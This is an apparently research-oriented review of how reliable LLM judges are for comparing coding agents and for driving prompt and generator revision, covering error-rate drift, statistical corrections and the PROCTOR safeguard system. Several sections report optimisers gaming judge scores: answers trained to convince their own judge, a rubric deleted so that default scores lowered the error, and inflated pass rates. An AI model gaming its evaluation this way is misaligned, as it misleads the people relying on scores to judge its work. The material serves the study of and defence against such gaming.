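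Some biases that affect choices between two answers have no exact equivalent when a judge looks for flaws in one design. A single schematic can't be swapped with another, but a judge may search its first page more carefully than its last. Length could lower or raise the number of reported flaws, since a long design might impress the judge or give it more places to find fault. A flattering label could make the judge report fewer defects of every kind, which would lower both its detection rate and its false-alarm rate. A choice between two answers can't separate those two effects.

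A tester could measure these biases and inconsistencies by planting the same fault in several copies of a program. One copy could have the fault near the beginning and another near the end, a third could be padded with harmless comments, and a fourth could be attributed to a senior engineer. Fault-free copies with the same changes would give the false-alarm rates. Delcourt and colleagues' 547 altered class diagrams would be a convenient starting point, because each is already labeled with the defect the judge should find.

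## One fixed judge comparing successive coding agents

A team can compare a new version of a coding agent with the old one by giving both the same tasks and having the same judge score their patches. If the judge's biases, such as leniency, affect both versions equally, they should mostly cancel out, and a higher score should mean a better agent.

This works only if the judge makes errors at the same rate for both versions. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of good patches and 20% of bad ones. If an acceptance counts as a positive, these are its true-positive rate (TPR) and false-positive rate (FPR). When a share *p* of an agent's patches are good, the share the judge accepts is

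*q* = *p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR

If an agent's true rate improves from 60% to 64%, its judged rate rises from 62.0% to 64.8%. The judged gain is 2.8 points instead of 4 because the judge's errors multiply the true gain by Youden's J (TPR − FPR), which is 0.7 here.

Now suppose that the new version's bad patches are more convincing, so the judge accepts 30% of them. The same improvement in true success rate takes the judged rate from 62.0% to 68.4%, a gain of 6.4 points. Even if the new version's true success rate had fallen to 57%, it would score 64.2% and look better than the old version.

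This differs from the problem in the Lean tests, where a fixed judge's rejections became less reliable mainly because fewer translations were wrong.

### Thirty-five agents and three judges

Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, measured how much these error rates change between real agents. The study used 35 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified, all of which ran in mini-SWE-agent, a simple agent program, with different models and settings. Li took their patches for the same 250 issues and the recorded test results. The agents' success rates ranged from 20% to 78%. Before collecting the verdicts, Li chose 20 pairs of successive versions, such as GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. Twelve of the pairs were model upgrades, and the others changed the reasoning effort, the agent program or the model variant.

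The judges saw the project's name, the issue and the patch, but not the test results. A fourth judge, Claude Opus 5.5, stopped returning verdicts partway through, so the main results cover three judges and 8,743 patches. The two error rates are medians across the 35 agents:

| Judge | Failed patches accepted | Range across agents | Passing patches rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 66% | 7.5–95% | 10% |
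| GPT-5 mini | 66% | 9.5–90% | 13% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40% | 2–69% | 22% |

The judges' false-acceptance rates could differ between agents partly because the agents failed different issues, so Li compared each agent's failed patches with other agents' failed patches for the same issue. The judges still accepted more of the stronger agents' failures. The rank correlation between an agent's success rate and the judges' false acceptances was 0.76 to 0.87, depending on the judge. The false-acceptance rate was 21 to 26 points higher for the stronger half of the agents than for the weaker half. The judges also accepted more of the stronger agents' passing patches, but this increase was smaller, so the judges became worse at telling good patches from bad as the agents improved.

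After seeing these results, Li repeated the test with eight configurations of OpenHands, another agent program, and found an average correlation of 0.94. The test used the same 250 issues, so it doesn't establish that the pattern holds for other software. A similar pattern appears in a set of 1,106 expert-labelled runs by web agents. All 15 automatic evaluators accepted the strongest agent's failures more often than other agents' failures on the same tasks, and accepted the weakest agent's failures less often. But the set covers only four agents, so the cause could be something other than their strength.

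The cause is unknown. Stronger agents may fail by smaller margins and leave patches that look almost right. If so, judges might accept more failed attempts on tasks that many other agents solved. They did on the web tasks, but on the coding issues they were 38 to 48 points less likely to accept a failed patch when all the other agents had solved the issue than when none had. This evidence is only indirect, because the number of agents that solve an issue is a poor measure of how close one particular patch came to being correct.

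Li also tested whether an agent's own account of its work makes judges more likely to accept its patch. In a randomised experiment on 21 agents and 100 issues, the judges sometimes received the agent's final message with the patch. The message changed the share of failed patches they accepted by between −1.5 and +0.6 points, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

### When the test results may be wrong

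The studies of bug fixes showed that tests can pass incorrect patches and fail correct ones. If the tests wrongly reject more of the stronger agents' patches, the judges may be right to accept those.

To check this, Li had GPT-5.5 review 489 of the patches. Li gave it the maintainers' fix and the tests, but not the test results or the judges' verdicts. It disagreed with the tests on 41 of 175 failed patches that most judges had accepted, and on 86 of 175 passing patches that most judges had rejected. Some of the judges' apparent errors may therefore be errors in the tests. But GPT-5.5 did not dispute the stronger agents' failures more often than the weaker agents', so wrong test results probably don't explain the pattern.

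GPT-5.5 is also a language model and may miss the same problems the judges miss. Li prepared a blind review of the same 489 patches by two people, but neither had submitted any labels when the study appeared. The results so far show how the judges' verdicts differ from test results, but not exactly how often the judges are wrong.

### Upgrades that the tests could not confirm

Li used three judges on 20 version pairs, which gave 60 comparisons. For each, Li calculated how far the judged difference was from the difference expected if the judge had the same error rates for both versions. The discrepancy was statistically detectable in 32 of the 60 comparisons. With simulated judges whose errors did not depend on the agent, it was detectable only about 1% of the time.

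On average, the discrepancy favoured the new version by 6.8 points. The judges overstated the improvements by only 2.8 points because their low J also made the real gains look smaller. The average absolute error in a comparison was 3.8 points, and the largest was 11.6.

A team might release a new version if the 95% confidence interval for its improvement lies entirely above zero. By that rule, the test results established an improvement in nine of the 20 pairs and were inconclusive for the other 11. Using the judges' verdicts alone, the team would have declared an improvement in eight of the 33 comparisons where the tests were inconclusive, and missed the improvement in three of the 27 comparisons where the tests established one.

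The eight comparisons are not independent, because five of them come from two pairs of agents. In the first pair, all three judges rated Claude Opus 4.5 higher than Opus 4, by 10 to 16 points, while the tests showed a gain of 4.0 points (interval −1.2 to 8.9). The second pair compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a later configuration that had higher reasoning effort and a newer agent program. Judged by GPT-5 mini and GPT-6 Sol, the later configuration gained 8.0 and 9.6 points, but the tests showed a change of −0.4. In the other six comparisons, the tests' best estimate was also an improvement, so the judges may have been right about the direction but too confident.

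In Li's simulations, judges with constant error rates made decisions that differed from those based on the tests about 33% of the time, compared with 18% for the real judges. Shrinkage makes the simulated judges miss real improvements, and the real judges' bias towards newer versions partly offset the shrinkage.

The judges were much better at ranking all 35 agents, with rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.79 with the tests. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) found a similar contrast with 25 configurations of customer-service agents. The main judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the agents' true success rates. But among pairs whose success rates differed by less than 10 points, the worse agent got the higher score 31% of the time, compared with under 1% for other pairs. Averaging four judges' scores did not help, because the judges tended to get the same pairs wrong. When pairs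 with a score gap within the noise were left undecided, the error rate fell to 15% of the remaining pairs.

Trusted labels don't always settle such comparisons either. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) found that the evidence often can't separate agents with similar ranks.

One of Li's judges did confidently choose the worse agent, though in a test of customer-service agents. On retail tasks, GPT-6 Sol scored GPT-4o 17.8 points ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the benchmark's own grader scored GPT-4o 9 points behind. The written policy prohibited agents from sending a message and using a tool in the same turn. Claude broke this rule about seven times per successful conversation, and GPT-4o about 0.5 times. GPT-6 Sol cited the rule in almost a third of its rejections of Claude's successful conversations. The grader checks only the final state of the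 database, so the judge applied a stricter standard. A team has to choose between the two standards before it can say which agent is better.

### Correcting new scores with old error rates

If a team knows a judge's error rates, it can try to correct for them. In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a formula for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models. It solves the earlier equation for the true rate:

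*p* = (*q* − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

The team first estimates the judge's two error rates on a calibration set, a sample that people have also labelled. The correction works even if the new work is better or worse than the calibration set, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. In simulations by Lee and colleagues that met this condition, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while the uncorrected ones almost never did. The team can therefore calibrate the judge once and reuse the rates for each new version only if the judge's error rates stay the same across versions.

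This is what happens in the earlier example, where the judge's FPR rises from 0.20 to 0.30:

| | Old version | New version | Gain | Error in gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True success | 60.0% | 64.0% | 4.0 | – |
| Judged success | 62.0% | 68.4% | 6.4 | 2.4 |
| Corrected with the old rates | 60.0% | 69.1% | 9.1 | 5.1 |
| Corrected with each version's own rates | 60.0% | 64.0% | 4.0 | 0 |

Correcting with the old rates more than doubles the error, from 2.4 to 5.1 points. Before correction, the extra false acceptances add 3.6 points (10% of the 36% of patches that are bad), and shrinkage removes 1.2. The correction eliminates the shrinkage but also divides the 3.6 points by the old J of 0.7. If the old J were 0.25, the error would be 14.4 points.

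The judges in Li's study had median J values of only 0.19 to 0.38 on the version pairs, so the correction could magnify a change in error rates by a factor of about three to five. Correcting with the old version's error rates raised the average error from 3.8 to 19.5 points and made 59 of the 60 comparisons worse. In 35% of all the comparisons, the corrected success rate was below 0% or above 100%.

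Part of the added error came from imprecise estimates of the old rates. The correction multiplied the error by about 1.5 to 1.7 even for simulated judges whose error rates did not depend on the agent, but by 5.2 for the real judges. The harm depends heavily on the judge, since on the patches that Claude Opus 5.5 managed to judge, its error rose only from 3.5 to 5.2 points.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows the same failure on biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points lower. Correcting both scores with one shared set of error rates widened that deficit to 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. When Fiedler estimated separate error rates for each model, the interval ran from −64 to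 +53 points, too wide to be useful.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and checking whether the values differ. This check would have exposed the problem in biology but not in mathematics, where the difference between the two models' J values was not statistically significant. There, the shared correction still put Qwen 9 points ahead with high confidence, although the models were almost equal.

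The correction also can't account for missed flaws when the judge reports none. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations with a transaction agent in which the judge flagged no defects, although people confirmed 23. Here a positive is a flag, so *q* is zero and the formula gives an estimate of zero or less.

Some teams keep a fixed set of human-labelled outputs and have the judge rescore them at intervals. *Who Drifted* (2026) shows that this can reveal whether the product or the judge has changed. But the set contains no patches from the new agent, so it can't reveal whether the judge handles those patches differently. Adjusting for a change of judge can also be difficult. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), using 40 such outputs to convert an old judge's scores to a new judge's scale helped with Qwen judges but made matters worse with Gemma.

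### Using a few trusted labels to correct many verdicts

Prediction-powered inference avoids the need to assume constant error rates. The judge assesses every task, and the team obtains trusted labels for a random sample of them. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) describes the aim as an interval that contains the average human rating but is as narrow as possible. The estimate is

labelled average + λ × (judge's average on all tasks − judge's average on the labelled tasks)

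where λ sets how much weight the judge gets. The original method uses λ = 1, while a later version, PPI++, chooses the value that should give the narrowest interval.

To compare two versions, the team gives each task a value of +1 if only the new version succeeds, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 otherwise. Suppose it has 250 tasks and labels 80. On those 80, the tests show a gain of 5 points and the judge reports 10. On all 250, the judge reports only 6, which suggests that the sample happened to favour the new version. With λ = 0.2, the estimate is 5 + 0.2 × (6 − 10), or 4.2 points. Even if the judge favours the new version, its exaggeration of the gain affects both the 6 and the 10 and cancels on average, because the labels come from the two versions being compared.

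The method is sound, but it only slightly reduced the number of labels needed in Li's study. With test results for 80 tasks and no judge, the 95% interval averaged 14.9 points wide. PPI++ narrowed it by about 5%, to 14.2 points. The original method widened it to 19.8 points because it gave full weight to a judge that was often wrong.

The possible saving depends on ρ, the correlation between the judged and true values across tasks. In the best case, each label is worth

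1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels without a judge. The median ρ in Li's comparisons was 0.21, and the average worth of a label was 1.08. The 80 labelled tasks therefore counted for about 87. An interval narrows only with the square root of the number of labels, so 8% more labels make it about 4% narrower, close to the measured saving.

The correlation is low partly because two successive versions mostly solve the same issues. In the 20 pairs, the outcomes differed on only 10% to 28% of the issues. Only those issues separate the versions, and the judge often can't tell the two patches apart on them. If its errors are independent, a judge that accepts 90% of good patches and 66% of bad ones would accept both patches on 59% of the issues where only one passes. It would also accept just one of the two patches on 45% of the issues where both fail, which would falsely indicate a difference.

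Judges can save more labelling in other settings. On the web agents, PPI++ narrowed the interval by 13%. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* reports intervals 15% narrower than those from labels alone on one set of tasks. But Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge no more accurate than the model it assesses can at best halve the number of labels needed, and the savings they measured in practice were smaller.

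A team may do better by using all its labels to measure success directly instead of calibrating a judge. This was true for all seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested with the Rogan–Gladen correction on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers. *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges* (2026), which combines judges' comparisons of a new model with older human comparisons, finds that more judge verdicts cannot remove the uncertainty in the human scores.

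### Auditing the versions being compared

Li recommends using the judge to decide which comparisons deserve closer study, then auditing the two versions' current outputs. For each audit, a team draws tasks at random, gets trusted labels for both versions on each task, and estimates the difference with PPI++. In simulated audits of 80 issues, about 94% of the PPI++ intervals contained the difference that the tests showed on the full set. Intervals based on the judge alone contained it in only 80% of the comparisons. Very small audits are less dependable, with PPI++ coverage of 89.5% at 20 issues.

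The number of labelled tasks needed to detect a true difference Δ is roughly

*n* = 7.85 × (*d* − Δ²) × (1 − ρ²) / Δ²

where *d* is the share of tasks on which the versions' outcomes differ. The 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the outcomes differ on a quarter of tasks and the true difference is 5 points, a team needs about 780 tasks without a judge. With a judge as informative as the median one in Li's coding comparisons, it needs about 740.

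Half of Li's 20 pairs differed by less than 5 points, so 250 issues are usually too few to settle such a comparison, even with a test result for every patch. Where no tests exist, an engineer would have to review two patches for each of the 740 tasks, or 1,480 in all. Detecting a difference of 10 points would take only about 180 tasks, if outcomes again differed on a quarter of them.

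## Revising a generator on a judge's reports

When a team uses a judge only to compare two agents, the judge's mistakes can mislead the team but don't change the agents. If the team then revises its generator to raise the judge's score, those mistakes also affect the work the generator produces.

Suppose a generator writes 100 programs, of which 60 are sound, 30 have a defect that the judge always notices, and 10 have a defect that it never notices. The judge passes 70. One revision of the generator repairs the 30 noticeable defects, which leaves 90 sound programs. Another replaces them with defects the judge misses, which leaves 60. The judge passes all 100 programs in both cases, so its score doesn't distinguish the real repair from the other revision. An automatic search will end up with whichever revision is easier to find.

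Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, produced this effect with school mathematics problems. Zhou trained a small model to give answers that the same model, acting as judge, would accept. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, but accuracy stayed at about 20%. The share of wrong answers that the judge accepted rose from 65% to 91%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the pass rate did not inflate. Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by suppressing the model's step-by-step reasoning. With reasoning, the gap between pass rate and accuracy was about 9 to 13 points instead of 74.

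A judge can also reward a quality that conflicts with correctness. In *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026), tuning a generator for a judge's novelty score cut the share of true hypotheses by 46–68%, partly because surprising claims are less often true.

### A judge improved by deleting its rubric

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on several months of running prompt searches in production, mostly for reviewing contracts but also for rating code. In each search, an optimiser model rewrites another language model's prompt. The other model then repeats its task, and the system keeps the new prompt if the score improves.

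In an early prototype, an optimiser revised the prompt of a judge that rated codebases from 1 to 5. The judge's ratings initially differed from the reference scores by 0.96 points on average. The optimiser replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. With no criteria to apply, the judge wrote loose prose without ratings. The program that read its output hit errors and silently filled in a 3 for every quality. The average error fell to 0.92, so the system selected the prompt without a rubric as the best one. A person discovered this in an audit.

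Average error favours guesses near the middle of the scale. If experts give four codebases 2, 3, 3 and 4, a judge that gives them 3, 4, 4 and 5 has the order right but an average error of 1. A program that always answers 3, without reading any code, has an average error of 0.5. The team could have caught the constant rating by checking whether the judge's scores rose and fell with the reference scores, or by counting unreadable output as a failure.

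### Four ways for a score to go wrong

Wahi sorts the failures into four classes (the paper counts eleven failures but lists twelve):

- **Judge bias.** In one contract, the judge treated a stray semicolon as more important than an illegal three-year term.
- **Faults in the surrounding program.** The default score of 3 is one. In another case, an agent returned correct answers as a list, and the scoring program crashed because it expected a different format.
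- **Wrong reference labels.** A bug marked some faulty contracts as compliant. An agent correctly reported missing tax clauses, the score counted this as an error, and the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt.
- **Gaming of the score.** One revision raised the pass rate for an agent's explanations from 23% to 80%, although the agent had become no better at finding defects.

A better judge would not have saved the tax rules, because the judge applied the wrong label faithfully.

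For code, Wahi worried most about the judge's bias towards tidy programs whose defects appear only at run time. One service allocated memory in a busy loop and never released it, which would eventually cause a crash. The judge gave the service 4 out of 5 for robustness and praised its conventional naming, while the expert gave it 1. The judge also gave 4 to an interface component that never closed its event subscriptions, while the expert gave it 2. A third codebase contained production passwords and silently discarded every error. The judge gave it 4 and called the error handling defensive. The judge had evidently read that code and treated the flaw as a strength, so Wahi doubts that telling a judge to pay more attention would help.

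Three chosen examples can't show how common leniency is, and other judges are too harsh. *Benchmarking Code LLM-as-a-Judge via Constrained Perturbation and Calibration* (2025) found that judges often underrated programs. They were also poor at identifying high-quality code among working programs, with a correlation of only 5% to 15% between their verdicts and the labels.

### Six rounds of rewriting the judge's prompt

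Wahi next tried to make the code judge agree better with the reference scores for 54 repositories. At Google, human corrections to a rubric had helped a judge recognise valid patches, but here four rounds of changes to the rubric and instructions achieved nothing. The published percentages imply these counts:

| Round | Change to the prompt | Exact matches (of 54) | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
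| 1 | Original rubric | 25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of each score | 24 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score caps for memory leaks | 25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score caps for unclosed subscriptions | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Explanation before the score | 28 | 0.57 |

The last round kept the rubric and only moved the score after the reasoning, because a judge that gives its score first can only justify it afterwards. Wahi reports a rise from 42.6% to 51.9%, which is five more repositories than in round 5 but only three more than with the original prompt. Each figure comes from one run, though Wahi says repeating an unchanged test usually changed the result by at most one case.

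The reference scores are also less reliable than they appear, because senior engineers scored only 15 of the repositories. A model scored the other 39, after being tuned to come within an average of 0.3 points of the engineers' scores. The judge matched the reference scores on 80% of the 15 repositories used to tune it, which leaves 16 matches among the other 39, or 41%. Wahi attributes the gap to overfitting. If the engineers scored those same 15, the difference between human and model scores may also contribute.

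Other evidence on output order is mixed. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained small models on judges' verdicts about medical and scientific answers. Judges that gave the verdict before the explanation produced the best model in 12 of 16 settings, often by a small margin. The advantage was clearest with the weaker judge, perhaps because a faulty explanation can lead such a judge to the wrong verdict. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that removing the explanation generally made judges worse on easier items and had mixed effects on harder ones. Wahi's result may not hold for a team's own judge, but both orders are easy to test.

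The same training experiments suggest that a judge's usefulness for revision depends on more than its accuracy. Ratings from 0 to 10 produced better models than true-or-false verdicts in 10 of 16 comparisons, although the ratings were not consistently more accurate. The ratings separated answers that the true-or-false judge had scored equally, so the model had more differences to learn from.

### Mechanical checks with final authority

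Wahi's remedy is a system called PROCTOR, which divides each revision of a prompt among several components:

1. A model called the Critic reads the failed cases and diagnoses the cause. It may not write prompt text.
2. The Optimiser drafts a small edit. It can't run tests or apply the edit.
3. Fixed rules reject an edit that makes too many changes, adds too many examples, tells the agent to use outside tools, or breaks the prompt's required format.
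4. The Teacher, an LLM judge, grades the edit on questions that rules can't settle, such as whether it states a general principle or merely memorises a test case.
5. The Orchestrator, the only component with access to files and tests, applies the edit and runs the test cases again. It undoes the edit if the pass rate falls.

The Teacher can reject an edit that satisfies the rules but can't approve one that breaks them. No component both proposes and applies a change, so an optimiser can't approve its own edits. PROCTOR also includes test cases that can't be passed honestly, so a perfect score triggers an audit.

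Wahi counted 13 rejections and reversals in roughly 50 revisions. In six of them, the edit passed the rules and the Teacher's review but lowered the pass rate in the rerun, once from 88.9% to 33.3%. The rerun was the most important safeguard because the Teacher only reads an edit, which can't show how the agent will behave with it. The 13 also include the deletion of the rubric, which a person caught. Wahi does not compare PROCTOR with a system that lacks these checks.

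Even the rerun depends partly on a judge. In the two suites of free-form contract work, an LLM judge decides whether each case passes, and the Orchestrator then compares two pass rates calculated from those verdicts. A rerun also would not have protected the tax rules, because deleting them raised agreement with the wrong label.

Fixed rules can also conflict with the models' instructions. The Optimiser's instructions allowed three new examples per edit, but the checks rejected any edit with more than one. Two of the 13 rejections came from this mismatch.

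The test suites had between 9 and 100 cases, most of them under 20, and all the models came from one family. Wahi's best evidence that the revisions generalise comes from the largest suite, where the pass rate rose by 10.5 points, or two cases, on the 19 cases kept out of the revision process.

### What the judge has to see

PROCTOR limits the damage from a bad verdict. Another way to reduce that damage is to give the judge the information it needs to reach a good verdict. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), a study from the company Hosho, compared judges with and without access to the material the work was supposed to follow.

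In one case, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages and answered that they did not give enough information. A judge given only this answer found no fault in three attempts. When it was also given the passages, it reported that one of them gave a price per square foot.

A more expensive judge did not make up for the missing source. Claude Opus 4.8 located errors with an F1 of 0.217 without the source, while Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 0.336 with it, at a tenth of the price or less. On 1,100 claims from other datasets, giving three judges the source document raised their balanced accuracy from between 0.57 and 0.59 to between 0.78 and 0.80. Ghafouri's clinical judges also improved when they could read the health record.

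When Kumar and colleagues gave the judge only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text, it found 91% of the errors, compared with 93% when it had the full source. False reports rose slightly, from 3.4 to 3.7 per sound answer. This was a single run on 166 answers.

Giving a judge the wrong material can be worse than giving it none. An unrelated document of similar length raised the number of false reports per sound answer from 12.4 to 20.9. Adding a human-written summary to the original news article lowered the judge's balanced accuracy from 0.77 to 0.62, because the judge flagged true statements that the summary had left out. A reference answer helped on questions with a single correct answer. Most design work is more like summarization, since a reference class diagram or schematic is only one of several acceptable designs.

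### When feedback makes the work worse

Kumar and colleagues then had models revise their work using the judge's reports. The main test used 1,080 responses to instructions with requirements that a program can check, such as a length limit or a required keyword. The responses had to meet 1,664 of these requirements in total. The judge listed defects in each response, the model that had written it revised it, and only the program graded the revision.

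They repeated the experiment with 300 factual questions and 300 arithmetic problems. These are the shares of requirements met or answers correct:

| Feedback | Instructions | Factual questions | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Report from an uninformed judge | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Report from an informed judge | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Only told to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
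| Perfect report from a program | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On instructions, a model that was only told to revise did far better than one that followed the uninformed judge's report. They fixed similar numbers of unmet requirements, 98 and 90 respectively, but the first model broke 56 requirements that the response had already met, while the second broke 331. The judge had wrongly complained about 185 of those 331, and the other 146 were side effects of edits aimed at something else.

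If *p* is the share of requirements met before a revision, *r* the share of unmet ones it fixes and *d* the share of met ones it breaks, the change is

(1 − *p*)*r* − *pd*

Revision therefore helps only when *p* is below *r*/(*r* + *d*). The better the work already is, the less revision can break before it does more harm than good. The published counts imply that the bare request fixed 37% and broke 4%, which puts the limit at 90%. The uninformed report fixed 34% and broke 24%, so its limit is 59%, far below the starting level of 84%.

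If the rates were constant, repeated revision would also settle at that limit. In a three-round test on 300 of the responses, revising on the uninformed judge's reports lowered the share of requirements met from 85% to 73%, then 71%, then 68%. With the bare request, the share ended at 90%. Acting only on the judge's most serious complaint reduced the first-round loss from 10 points to 4.

In the instruction test, the uninformed judge saw the response without any of the instructions, which is an extreme handicap. In a more realistic version, the judge saw the user's request but not the requirements, as if they were in a separate system prompt. Its reports still lowered the share of requirements met by 8 points. On factual questions, the judge saw the question but not the source, and its reports did about as much harm as a bare request to revise.

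A bare request to revise is not a safe default for arithmetic either. It made 69 of 265 correct solutions wrong and, by the published figures, fixed 11 of the 35 wrong ones. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model can reread an instruction and check its response against it, but has nothing new to consult about a finished calculation. They think pressure to revise therefore leads it to change correct answers.

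An informed judge does not always help. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge, informed reports slightly lowered the arithmetic score. With Claude Haiku 4.5, informed reports raised all three scores by 6 to 16 points, while uninformed reports again lowered all three.

Kumar and colleagues wrote down their predictions before the runs, but only 32 of the 81 they tested met the bar they had set. About 18 more missed the bar but went in the predicted direction. Successful predictions included that an uninformed judge's reports would break more than they fixed and that the losses would grow with each round. The team proposed their explanation, that the precision of a report determines how much harm it does, after seeing the instruction results. The predictions were in a private repository, so outsiders can't confirm when the team wrote them.

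### Bug hunts and redrawn tables

The same thing happens with code. Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, repeatedly asked two small models to find and fix bugs in C++ programs, without giving them tests or telling them what the programs were for. The models reported bugs in correct programs. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made one small edit at a time, starting from correct programs, each step broke 29% of the programs that worked and repaired 6% of those that didn't. At those rates, the share of correct programs would settle at about 17%. Sometimes a model kept adding and removing the same change. Rewriting the whole file did less damage to correct programs. The test used only 20 programming problems, and stronger models may do better.

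Revision can do harm for reasons other than what the judge reports. Kim (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, had a model convert pictures of tables into web code and revise the result seven times using comments from a judge that could see the picture. A program scored each version from 0 to 1 on how closely it matched the correct table. The average score fell from 0.792 to 0.772 for 476 tables from financial reports and barely changed for 272 tables from other documents.

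Kim repeated the process on 99 of the financial tables, replacing the judge's comments with a general request to improve, and the loss was the same size. The model often rearranged a correct table in an attempt to improve its layout. Some of these changes may not be real errors, since the program penalises any departure from the dataset's layout conventions.

Kim also tested whether the judge could at least choose the best of the eight versions. Some versions were better than the first, but on the financial tables, always keeping the first worked better than every method of choosing based on the judge's scores. The judge often gave different versions the same score, and it ranked them differently when asked again.

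In a test without the judge's comments, telling the model to keep the table's structure unless the picture clearly contradicted it reduced severe losses from 3.6% to 0.8% of the financial tables, but did not improve the tables on average. Kim recommends adding a deterministic check for structural changes, which would catch a rearranged table even when the judge rates it highly. For code, *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) evaluates a reviewer by whether the final program is more correct than the draft, and counts errors fixed separately from errors introduced.
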